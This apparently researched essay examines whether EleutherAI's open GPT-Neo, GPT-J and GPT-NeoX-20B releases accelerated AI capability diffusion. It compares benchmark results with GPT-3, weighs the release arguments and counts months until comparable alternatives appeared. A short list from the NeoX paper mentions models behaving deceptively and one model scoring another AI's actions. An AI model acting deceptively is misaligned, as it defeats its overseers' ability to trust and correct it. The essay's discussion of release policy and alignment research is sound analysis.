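# Did EleutherAI's open GPT-3 replications speed the spread of AI capabilities?

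## What did EleutherAI release, and how close did it come to GPT-3?

EleutherAI is a volunteer research group that formed on the chat platform Discord in July 2020. In 2021 and 2022 it published three families of language models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, as open imitations of GPT-3. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in 2020 and kept it on its own servers, whereas anyone could download, run and alter EleutherAI's models. Critics say the releases sped up the spread of AI capabilities and reduced the lead of the companies with the strongest systems. Defenders reply that the models trailed those systems by a wide margin and gave safety researchers something to study. Much of the disagreement is about what the models could do and what people mean by "sped up".

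### Language models and GPT-3

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and computes how likely each token is to come next. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Developers start with more or less random values and feed in billions of tokens, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the values so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The learned values are called weights, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without its maker's consent.

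This long first round of training, called pretraining, takes most of the money. Fine-tuning is a further, much cheaper round on a smaller body of text that adapts the model to a particular use, such as answering customers' questions. EleutherAI published pretrained models and left the fine-tuning to others. GPT-J just continues the text it is given. On *GPT-J 6B*, the web page that accompanies the model's weights, EleutherAI cautions that GPT-J will not respond to a prompt as ChatGPT does, because OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions.

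OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) as eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. "GPT-3" alone usually means the largest. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and worked in much the same way, so the main difference was size. GPT-3 could perform tasks it had not been trained for, given only an instruction (zero-shot) or a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces OpenAI results in which average accuracy over 42 standard tests rises with the number of parameters, and few-shot accuracy rises fastest. Participants in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its training data.

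OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. It sold access through an API, which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive text back, so OpenAI could set conditions or cut a customer off. The API was still a large business for its time. In June 2021 VentureBeat reported that more than 300 apps used GPT-3 and that it generated 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI offered four sizes, Ada, Babbage, Curie and DaVinci, without confirming how big they were. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on EleutherAI's largest model, adopts estimates of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, respectively. These estimates matter because most comparisons with EleutherAI's models use Curie and DaVinci.

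### The three releases

EleutherAI was founded to produce a public replication of GPT-3. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, the early participants were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning, and the group has no formal membership, so anyone can join the Discord server and take part. OpenAI had not released its training text, so the volunteers first assembled their own, the Pile. It contains about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, web pages, books, film subtitles and code. Google's TPU Research Cloud and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the computing power.

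| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Licence | Training hardware | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | MIT | Google TPUs | the Pile |
| GPT-J | 4 June 2021 | 6 billion | Apache 2.0 | Google TPUs (a v3-256 pod) | the Pile, 402 billion tokens |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | Apache 2.0 | 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs | the Pile, about 470 billion tokens |

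TPUs and GPUs are chips suited to machine-learning arithmetic. Both licences allow commercial use and modification. The last token count is the batch size multiplied by the number of training steps that Black and colleagues report.

Secondary accounts disagree on some of the release dates, so first-hand records are the better guide. EleutherAI's first-anniversary post (2021) dates the GPT-Neo release to 21 March, as does the group's archived copy of the code, *GPT-Neo* (2021). The post also links to the GPT-J announcement, whose URL contains the date 4 June 2021, and *GPT-J*, the documentation from the model host Hugging Face, gives the same date. The March date therefore applies only to GPT-Neo, and the July 2021 date for GPT-J in The Decoder's *GPT-3 alternative* is wrong. GPT-NeoX-20B has two dates because EleutherAI (2022) announced the model a week before opening the download, a delay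 it described as a thank-you to its compute donors.

The volunteers trained each model with modest resources. InfoQ (2021) reports that GPT-J took about five weeks to train. By EleutherAI's own estimates, training GPT-J took about one twentieth as much computation as training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks, on 96 GPUs.

EleutherAI's models were replications of GPT-3 only in a loose sense, because EleutherAI had no copy of the trained model and worked from OpenAI's published description. Black and colleagues took most of GPT-NeoX-20B's architecture from that description. They could not afford to search for good training settings at full scale, so they set the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) by interpolating between the values OpenAI had published for its 13-billion and 175-billion models, and they copied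 the larger model's batch size. Unlike GPT-3, GPT-NeoX-20B encodes word order differently, runs two parts of each layer in parallel for speed, and uses a vocabulary drawn from the Pile, which represents program code in fewer tokens. It was also trained on different text, which the paper describes as "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in any comparison with GPT-3.

### GPT-Neo and GPT-J against GPT-3 models of their own size

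The release notes for GPT-J compare EleutherAI's models with GPT-3 versions of several sizes on four tests. A model has to predict the last word of a passage in LAMBADA, choose the most sensible continuation of a scene in HellaSwag, identify the person or thing that a pronoun refers to in Winogrande, and choose the better way to carry out a practical task in PIQA. The scores are the percentages of questions the models answered correctly without being shown worked examples.

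| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 57.2 | 55.0 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 54.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 67.1 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | 69.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

GPT-Neo scored 2.6 to 7 points below GPT-3 models of equal size. The 2.7-billion-parameter version did about as well as the GPT-3 with half as many parameters. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, told VentureBeat that GPT-Neo "somewhat underperforms equal-sized GPT-3 models". Lack of computation does not explain the shortfall, since by EleutherAI's estimate the 2.7-billion GPT-Neo used about 40 percent more of it than the GPT-3 of the same size. The volunteers also had OpenAI's paper to work from. In the anniversary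 post they recall "so many problems with the codebase", which may be part of the reason.

GPT-J closed that gap, scoring within 1.5 points of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all four tests and slightly above it on Winogrande. The table's GPT-3 scores are OpenAI's published figures, and EleutherAI warns that differences in test procedure might make them not directly comparable with GPT-J's. But when EleutherAI tested Curie through the API with its own software, the largest difference from GPT-J was 2.4 points, on HellaSwag. Black and colleagues later compared GPT-J with Curie on more tasks. GPT-J scored slightly lower on most of them and much lower on one, a small test of pronoun resolution. Overall, GPT-J seems similar to Curie and probably slightly weaker. Neither EleutherAI nor OpenAI had removed all the test questions from the training text, so memorization may have raised some of the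 scores for both groups' models.

Against the 175-billion model, GPT-J was 4.5 to 13 points behind.

### GPT-NeoX-20B against Curie and DaVinci

OpenAI never sold a 20-billion-parameter model, so GPT-NeoX-20B has no exact OpenAI counterpart. It falls between Curie and DaVinci in size and, for the most part, in performance. The table shows some of the zero-shot results from Black and colleagues, again in percent. They used a different HellaSwag set-up from the GPT-J notes, so scores from the two tables are not directly comparable.

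| Task | GPT-J | Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | DaVinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| PIQA | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 26.7 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 26.7 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
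| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 34.2 |

EleutherAI's models clearly beat GPT-3 models of similar size at arithmetic. GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly almost ten times as often as Curie, and GPT-NeoX-20B even passed DaVinci at two-digit subtraction. Black and colleagues attribute this to the many equations in the Pile and warn against treating it as evidence of better mathematical reasoning. They cite Razeghi and colleagues, who found that GPT-J did best on the sums that occur most often in its training text.

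Black and colleagues give scores for Curie, GPT-NeoX-20B and DaVinci on sixteen ordinary language tasks. DaVinci beats GPT-NeoX-20B on fourteen of them. The exceptions are PROST and a logic test on which the two are level within the margin of error. On a simple average of the sixteen, GPT-NeoX-20B scores 1.4 points above Curie and 3.7 points below DaVinci, which puts it about a quarter of the way from Curie to DaVinci. That is about what its size would predict, or slightly less, since on a logarithmic scale its 20 billion parameters are a third of the way from Curie's 6.7 billion to DaVinci's 175 billion.

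The Decoder nonetheless told its readers that GPT-NeoX-20B "comes close to OpenAI's largest GPT-3 variant in benchmarks". The announcement does offer some support. EleutherAI averaged seven language tasks there, with 49.3 percent for GPT-NeoX-20B and 54.0 for DaVinci, a gap of under five points. But Curie's average was 48.6. If a gap of that size counts as close, then Curie, with about one twenty-sixth of DaVinci's parameters, was close to DaVinci as well, and the word no longer separates a small GPT-3 from the largest. (The announcement also seems to have two rows of the table switched for every model except GPT-NeoX-20B: its HellaSwag figure for Curie is the one that the paper gives for another test. The switch leaves the averages alone.)

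Averages of this kind understate the differences between the models because several of the tests are so hard for all of them that scores sit near the level of guessing. The clearest case is the Hendrycks test, a large set of exam-style questions with four answer choices, where blind guessing earns 25 percent. In EleutherAI's announcement, Curie scored 27.2 percent, GPT-NeoX-20B 29.0 and DaVinci 33.4, so DaVinci's margin over guessing was about twice that of GPT-NeoX-20B. DaVinci also had a large lead in factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself and guessing gains almost nothing, DaVinci answered 41 percent of questions correctly and GPT-NeoX-20B 26 percent.

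Few-shot results are better evidence that GPT-NeoX-20B came close to GPT-3. With five worked examples in the prompt, it gained six percentage points on average, while another group's open 13-billion-parameter model gained less than two. GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 57 to 99 percent. Black and colleagues call its five-shot performance on the Hendrycks test "dominant" compared with GPT-3, but that claim is about performance for a given model size. They could not afford to run GPT-3 on their own five-shot tests and reused older published scores for the Hendrycks test, so they did not measure the five-shot gap to DaVinci on most tasks. The gap probably did not vanish, because larger models gained more from examples in OpenAI's own results. The paper also contains no coding tests, although the group designed much of the model with code in mind.

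EleutherAI matched the second-largest GPT-3 model on the API about a year after OpenAI's paper appeared and passed it by a modest margin eight months later, but it did not match the largest. Its early website had promised to "replicate a GPT-3 sized model" and give it away, but none of its three releases was that large.

### Four meanings of "accelerated"

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability, or of the means of producing it, from its first developer to others. Publishing GPT-J was diffusion almost by definition. Whether it "accelerated AI" is harder to say, because the phrase covers at least four claims, and a person can accept one and reject another without contradiction.

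The claim about wider access is that more people could use, or use more freely, something OpenAI had already built. OpenAI was selling text generation at Curie's level before GPT-J existed. Open weights let people use and alter a model without OpenAI's charges, conditions or supervision. Users still needed suitable hardware. Hugging Face notes that loading GPT-J at full precision takes at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Black and colleagues recommend two high-end consumer graphics cards or one professional card for running GPT-NeoX-20B.

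EleutherAI's work may have helped other groups that train and publish their own models to get further, or to make the same progress sooner. The by-products of that work may matter more here than the model weights. Phang and colleagues count the Pile and EleutherAI's testing software among the resources that many language-modelling groups now use. These can remain useful long after better models have replaced GPT-J.

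The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Black and colleagues, who built GPT-NeoX-20B, ranked it thirteenth in size among models of its type, and others had already passed 500 billion parameters, so the leading developers had little to learn from its weights. Any effect on the frontier would have to be indirect, for example through rivalry. Critics often confuse faster progress at the frontier with a shrinking of the closed labs' lead, which is the time between one of them reaching a capability and others reaching it. A lead can shrink while the frontier advances no faster than before, although a lab that sees its lead shrinking may speed up its work.

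People who study how models fail, or how their internal computations produce their outputs, may have learned things from open weights that they could not have learned through an API. If so, the releases also sped up safety research, which most of their critics want to go faster.

All four claims are about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had EleutherAI published nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that another group would have released a model as good as GPT-J six months later. Then GPT-J gave people access six months earlier, and any product or misuse that began after those six months would probably have come about anyway. Raw counts of use don't measure this effect. EleutherAI reported more than 100,000 downloads of its models by its first anniversary in July 2021, but without those models, some of the people who downloaded them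 would have paid OpenAI, some would have waited for another open model, and some would have gone without.

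## Why did EleutherAI release the models, and what did it hold back?

Connor Leahy had already argued in public about whether to publish a language model before he co-founded EleutherAI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that larger models tend to write more coherent text and that it worried about people misusing them. It chose a staged release, in which it would publish the larger versions one at a time and study the risks in between.

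Leahy, then an undergraduate, trained his own model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. Google gave him most of the computing power for free, and he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the rest. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July. He defended the plan in an essay of about 11,000 words and asked readers to try to talk him out of it.

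Leahy still leaned towards publishing after three OpenAI employees spoke with him for an hour. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, then persuaded him not to, with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of waiting when one of them had a safety concern. If they mocked or overtook whoever delayed, everyone would learn to skip the checks. Leahy called off the release within a week of announcing it, though he stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2.

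Leahy's model was also much worse than he had first claimed. His testing code was faulty, and he had mixed training text with test text. The model was weaker than the smallest GPT-2. He knew this when he cancelled its release, and he called the decision mostly symbolic. He did publish his training code and two smaller models. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, and a week later Leahy released his own 1.5-billion-parameter version. He calls it "inferior" in the notes to his code, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

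OpenAI's delay did not stop researchers at Brown University from replicating GPT-2 from published information before OpenAI released the full model, according to AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Larger language models had also come out by then. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". Both OpenAI and Leahy ended up treating GPT-2 as practice for something more dangerous.

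### The 2021 case for publishing

Two years later, Leahy argued for release in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which EleutherAI published in June 2021, the same month it released GPT-J. The post says the group is "quite certain" that building and releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm, and gives three arguments.

**Some safety research needs the weights of large models.** Leahy thought that the first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, might be little more than a scaled-up transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. In that case, researchers could already study the predecessors of the dangerous systems. Interpretability, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, requires the weights. Some abilities, such as learning from a few examples in the prompt, show up clearly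 only in large models. Other people in AI safety had told Leahy to make do with GPT-2 and challenged him to name three experiments that needed something bigger. He later said that he could have, but that the request missed the point because he had learned most from building large models and examining them closely without a fixed experiment in mind.

GPT-3 had existed for a year without a catastrophe, and he inferred from this that models of its scale were "not world-endingly dangerous" and that the release was safe. The inference seems sound for the worst outcomes, but it gives little reassurance about fraud or spam. GPT-3 was also behind OpenAI's API that year, so its record is weak evidence about what people would do with the weights when nobody supervised their use.

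**Leahy thought more than 99 percent of the harm from GPT-3's release came when OpenAI published the paper.** He reasoned that the paper showed how simple such a model was to build, and that anyone with enough money could copy the result if performance kept improving predictably with size. By his account, OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best. He named six large models from other developers as evidence that the copying was under way. But two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper, so they can't be evidence that others were copying it.

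The post gives no calculation for the 99 percent, which is best read as a strong opinion. The argument depends mostly on another premise. Leahy expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to cause more than 99 percent of the damage, and he assumed they were rich or determined enough to get a model whatever EleutherAI did. If he was right, free weights add almost nothing to the harm. But if many people with little money and modest skill cause a large share of the harm, free weights matter a good deal, because those people could not have trained a model themselves.

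Leahy wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "then just about anyone can". This is hard to reconcile with the argument about safety research, because if just about anyone could, academics would not need EleutherAI to do it for them. A few months earlier he had told VentureBeat that the work was "very, very hard" and took "unreasonable amounts of computer hardware", which fits the group's own history better. When the post came out, the largest model the volunteers had published had 2.7 billion parameters. The two arguments are compatible only if expense keeps out poor researchers but not the people who would do serious harm.

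Leahy argued that restricting models does not protect public debate. He saw machine-written text as part of a long-running attack on people's ability to tell what is true, in which troll farms and social media algorithms already spread disinformation cheaply. When companies put a model behind a paid API and called this safety, he considered it "security theatre". He compared language models to Photoshop, since society coped with doctored photographs by learning about them rather than by banning the software. He had also told VentureBeat that the price of convincing digital content would keep falling whether or not EleutherAI released anything.

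OpenAI had partly accepted the point about countermeasures, giving easier detection of GPT-2's output as a reason for publishing the full model and its weights. But it did so at the end of a nine-month process, and Leahy's argument does not explain why learning to cope requires immediate release. The comparison with troll farms is also inconclusive, because language models can add to disinformation even if troll farms produce more of it, and a cost comparison made in 2021 becomes outdated as the models get better and cheaper.

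The GPT-2 episode is a reason to distrust firm forecasts from either side. In *GPT-2 five years later*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at about 20 dollars. He also quotes Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI employees who spoke with Leahy in 2019, conceding that a person can be right about a future danger but is unlikely to get its timing right.

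### The alignment argument in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper

The paper on the largest model is more explicit about the danger. Alignment means making AI systems do what people want without harmful side effects. In its February 2022 version, Black and colleagues write that transformative AI is approaching and will do catastrophic damage if it is not aligned with human values. They see a significant chance that developers will build it mostly with existing techniques. Alignment work that assumes this, called prosaic alignment, needs present-day models to work on.

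They name five lines of research that GPT-NeoX-20B could support:

- reverse-engineering the model's computations to catch deceptive behaviour before it causes harm
- using the model's knowledge of human values to score the actions of another AI system
- getting the model to write out its reasoning so that people can check it
- studying the characters that a model imitates when the prompt calls for one, as stand-ins for AI agents
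- using the model as an assistant in alignment research

EleutherAI notes that the model is "not the system we need to align" and hopes only that results from it will carry over. An API is enough for part of this work, but it does not let researchers inspect or change the weights, and many methods for controlling a model need further training. EleutherAI also published the weights from every thousandth training step, about 150 snapshots in all, so that researchers could follow how abilities develop during training.

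The paper concedes that the release might speed up capabilities research and so leave less time to solve alignment, but it gives two reasons to expect a small effect. The most aggressive developers would gain little from a model that "significantly trails the state of the art", and everybody already knew the most valuable lesson from large language models, which was that scaling them up works. The paper also argues that, since nobody could stop capabilities research altogether, work that advances alignment more than it advances capabilities lowers the overall risk to humanity.

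That last step is harder than it sounds, because the two kinds of progress have no common unit. It is clearer to compare them in terms of time. Suppose alignment researchers together make *r* units of progress a year, and a release brings dangerous AI forward by *t* years. They would then lose *r* × *t* units of progress, so the release has to add more than that to be worthwhile. The authors thought *t* was close to zero, in which case even a small contribution would be enough. Their critics think *t* is larger, mainly because of the indirect effects of rivalry between developers. The paper doesn't estimate *t*, and doing so would be hard.

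The paper's case for release also depends on the model's capability falling within a fairly narrow range. Black and colleagues say that many research questions require models "as close to the cutting edge as possible", but also that the release is safe because the model is far from the cutting edge. Both can be true of a particular model at a particular time, if it is good enough to show interesting behaviour and too weak to teach the leading labs anything. Black and colleagues seem to recognise this, as they write that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and urge other developers to think carefully about what they publish, how and when.

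In April 2022 Black and colleagues revised the paper to name "ethics and alignment researchers" as the intended users, and wrote in a heading that giving them access "will prevent harm". They called the public release the paper's most important contribution and said that fear of public harm was the main reason other groups gave for keeping their models private. They said they took those fears seriously but left a thorough analysis for elsewhere.

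Later evidence can count for or against each of these claims.

| Claim | Would support it | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs the weights of large models | Good safety papers that inspected or altered these models and that GPT-2 or an API could not have supported | Few such papers, or papers that would have worked as well on smaller models |
| The GPT-3 paper had done nearly all the damage | Other groups publish similar models at about the same time without EleutherAI's help | Abuse that starts with EleutherAI's models and had no ready substitute |
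| Restriction does not protect public debate | Propagandists keep to cheaper methods or get their text from commercial services | Campaigns that turn to open models because a closed provider refused them |
| GPT-NeoX-20B helps alignment more than capabilities | Alignment researchers use it and leading labs ignore it | Leading labs copy from it or speed up because of it |

Several of EleutherAI's premises were forecasts. Nobody knew in 2021 whether transformative AI would come from scaled-up transformers, whether scaling would keep working, or whether many safety researchers would use the models. The claims that interpretability research needs model weights and that several companies had already built very large models were matters of fact.

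### The limits EleutherAI set itself

EleutherAI never had a rule that it would publish everything. Leahy has said so repeatedly, partly because outsiders assumed it did. He says the group judged each release on its merits and would not publish a model or method that pushed the frontier forward. The 2021 post says the group would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what such a system might do.

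A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so that example never came close to limiting what EleutherAI released. The general rule compares a model with the largest that anyone has built, including models that the public cannot download. GPT-NeoX-20B passed easily, although Black and colleagues believed it was the largest dense language model ever released to the public. (A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token.) Applied consistently, the rule would let EleutherAI publish almost anything once a closed lab had built something bigger and no disaster had followed. A limit that rises with the frontier is consistent with the group's reasoning, but it restrains releases much less than a fixed limit would.

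Leahy says that EleutherAI also kept quiet for a time about at least two ways of getting more out of language models, which its volunteers had found before anyone else. He has identified one as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user improves a model's reasoning by getting it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The group later published that idea, and he has not said what the other one was. He believes that he showed a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who could confirm the story. Until someone does, the claim to have been first rests on Leahy's word. The February 2022 paper discusses making a model split problems into steps or write an "internal monologue", so the idea was public by then.

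Holding ideas back conflicts with how the group describes itself. The abstract of the retrospective by Phang and colleagues says that EleutherAI does its research "entirely in public", so that anyone can observe and contribute at every stage. The introduction says "primarily in the public eye", which leaves room for exceptions and is probably more accurate. Leahy has acknowledged that a volunteer group open to all cannot keep secrets very well. Conjecture, the alignment company he founded in late 2021 with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, keeps its work private by default and decides case by case what to publish. Leahy denies that this reflects a change of mind about EleutherAI's releases. He has conceded that publishing GPT-J may have been a mistake, but he doubts it and points to interpretability papers that used the model.

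### Why the series ended at 20 billion parameters

In early 2021 Leahy and his colleagues at EleutherAI told VentureBeat that they hoped to publish a model similar to the full GPT-3 as soon as August. They had worked out that training one on Google's donated chips would take at least two years. CoreWeave then offered its own hardware in exchange for an open model that its customers could use. The team expected the weights to take up 350 to 700 gigabytes, and planned to derive a version about a tenth of the size that would be easier to run. EleutherAI did not release such a model by August, and the last of the series, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out six months later.

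In 2023 a member of EleutherAI gave several reasons why the group had stopped building larger models. It did not want to join a race to build them, and few users had the hardware to run anything much bigger. Nobody was available to lead the work, a larger model would have needed more training text than the group had, and Meta had by then released a model of GPT-3's size.

The rest of the record is consistent with the practical reasons. The weights of a full-size copy of GPT-3 would take up 350 gigabytes, enough to fill about fifteen high-end consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, while GPT-NeoX-20B needs two. At GPT-NeoX-20B's efficiency, training a 175-billion-parameter model would have taken about fourteen months on the same 96 GPUs, even with no more text than OpenAI had used. EleutherAI had also lost leaders, as Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture. Leahy later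 compared getting things done at EleutherAI to herding cats, since volunteers tended to drop the boring tasks, and he missed the free time that the pandemic had given them.

It is harder to confirm that reluctance to race held the group back. In June 2021 it was still describing a very large open model as its best-known project, and if the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99 percent of the damage, a 175-billion-parameter copy would have added little. Members may have changed their minds as competition between companies grew, or they may have disagreed all along. The member's account does not show whether this reluctance or a shortage of machines and people was decisive. If the shortage stopped the group, its choice of 20 billion parameters is not much evidence of caution.

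### The staged release that EleutherAI did not try

Critics in the AI safety community accept that the arguments for publishing these particular models were plausible, but they fault how EleutherAI did it. The group could have given vetted researchers early access and published the weights later. The critics consider not doing so an avoidable mistake, because a delay would have had little downside and would have strengthened the habit of checking before release. EleutherAI did hold back GPT-NeoX-20B's weights for a week, but only as a courtesy to the compute donors.

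OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages, using the months between releases to work with outside partners and study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Other developers had followed to some extent. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in increments, and Hugging Face held back some of its internal models.

EleutherAI's releases somewhat resembled a staged release, since each model was larger than the last and gave the public some experience before the next one arrived. But the dates seem to have depended on when training finished, and EleutherAI did not, in its published reasoning, make any release conditional on how people had used the previous model. The team did screen the Pile for bias and leave out some sources it found unacceptable, and Leahy said that it kept studying how the models behaved.

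One reasonable reply is that someone has to do the vetting, and EleutherAI relied on volunteers. Vetting also tends to favour people with university posts or contacts, while the 2021 post focused mainly on researchers with few resources. Early access may not stay restricted, either. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. That happened after EleutherAI's last release and could not have influenced it, but it shows how short the protected period can be. The Brown replication shows that other people may replicate a model before its developer releases it.

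None of these replies shows that trying would have done harm. If the main benefit was safety research, a few months of access for anyone with a credible project would have provided much of it. If the paper had already done the damage, the delay would have prevented very little misuse, but it would have done little harm and would have been useful as a precedent. Shlegeris had made that case to Leahy in 2019 about a model that posed no danger, and Leahy had accepted it, writing that postponing a release for further evaluation should be normal practice. The 2021 post doesn't mention precedent, and its reasons for treating GPT-3-style models as safe to publish apply at least as well to the GPT-2 copy that Leahy had held back.

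## Would someone else soon have released comparable models?

How much EleutherAI's releases changed depends on how long people would otherwise have waited for something as good. One can roughly estimate that wait by counting the months from each EleutherAI release until a different group published the weights of an English-language model that was at least as good. EleutherAI's own later models don't count, because they would not have existed either.

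### The alternatives

The table lists the main alternatives from 2020 to early 2023, with EleutherAI's models in italics. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Date | Model and developer | Size | Language | Who could get the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Megatron-11B (Facebook) | 11 | English | anyone | MIT |
| *March 2021* | *GPT-Neo* | *1.3, 2.7* | *English* | *anyone* | *MIT* |
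| April 2021 | PanGu-α (Huawei) | 13 and 200 | Chinese | anyone, for the 13 only | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA (Naver) | 204 | Korean | nobody outside | none |
| *June 2021* | *GPT-J* | *6* | *English* | *anyone* | *Apache 2.0* |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 | English | nobody outside; paid API | none |
| October 2021 | T0 (BigScience) | 11 | English | anyone | Apache 2.0 |
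| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | 530 | English | nobody outside | none |
| December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 | English | nobody outside | none |
| December 2021 | Fairseq dense models (Meta) | 6.7 and 13 | English | anyone | unclear: MIT or research only |
| *February 2022* | *GPT-NeoX-20B* | *20* | *English* | *anyone* | *Apache 2.0* |
| May 2022 | OPT, smaller sizes (Meta) | up to 30, later 66 | English | anyone | noncommercial |
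| May 2022 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 175 | English | approved researchers | noncommercial |
| May 2022 | UL2 (Google) | 20 | English | anyone | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM (BigScience) | 176, and smaller versions | 46 languages | anyone | Responsible AI License: commercial use allowed, listed harmful uses banned |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B (Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI) | 130 | English, Chinese | approved applicants | noncommercial |
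| February 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | 7 to 65 | mostly English | approved researchers, until the weights leaked in March | noncommercial |

Many of these models could not have replaced GPT-J for someone who wanted to run one in English. Four companies or partnerships withheld all their weights, and Huawei released only a Chinese-language model.

It is harder to say whether T0 and UL2 count as comparable models. They follow the design of T5, an older Google model that turns one text into another, such as a question into an answer, instead of continuing a text as GPT-style models do. Hugging Face's *Google's T5* (2020) lists the 11-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0 seven months before GPT-Neo came out. Hugging Face warned that its weights took up more than 40 gigabytes, too much for most single GPUs. Anyone who needed a summariser or a question-answering tool could already fine-tune T5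 and sell the result, and from October 2021 T0 could answer many kinds of question without further training. But T5 and T0 were poor at writing long passages of free text, which a novelist or a spammer would want from GPT-J. Black and colleagues left the T5 family out of their comparisons because their tests assume a GPT-style model, and the main count below leaves it out too.

Facebook published Megatron-11B in April 2020, before EleutherAI existed, and it had four times as many parameters as the larger GPT-Neo. But the developers' notes, fairseq's *Megatron-11b*, specify eight GPUs even for testing, and Black and colleagues could not get the published code to work. They had also heard that the model was weaker than GPT-J. The notes give only its score at predicting Wikipedia text, which isn't enough to rank it against GPT-Neo on the usual tests. The count assumes that most people couldn't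 run Megatron-11B, but for anyone who could, GPT-Neo may have brought forward nothing.

### Counting the months

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo on 21 March 2021. The next English GPT-style weights from another group came from Meta's AI researchers in December, so without EleutherAI the wait would have been nine months. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's work on models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers also trained ordinary dense models of up to 13 billion parameters, mainly as a baseline, and published them through Fairseq, Meta's software toolkit for language research. The 6.7-billion-parameter version was about as good as GPT-J and so better than GPT-Neo.

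**GPT-J** came out on 4 June 2021, a little over six months before the same Meta models. The 6.7-billion-parameter Meta model is nearly the same size as GPT-J. The 13-billion-parameter one was probably better at ordinary language tasks, since Black and colleagues initially judged it as good as or slightly better than GPT-NeoX-20B, which beat GPT-J on most tests.

**GPT-NeoX-20B** came out on 9 February 2022, two months after the Fairseq models. If the 13-billion-parameter Fairseq model was as good, a comparable model was already available. If it wasn't, the next candidates were the larger OPT models, which Meta published on 3 May. OPT-30B was 50 percent larger than GPT-NeoX-20B and close to the GPT-3 models in quality for its size, so it was probably at least as good, which would make the wait for a comparable model three months at most.

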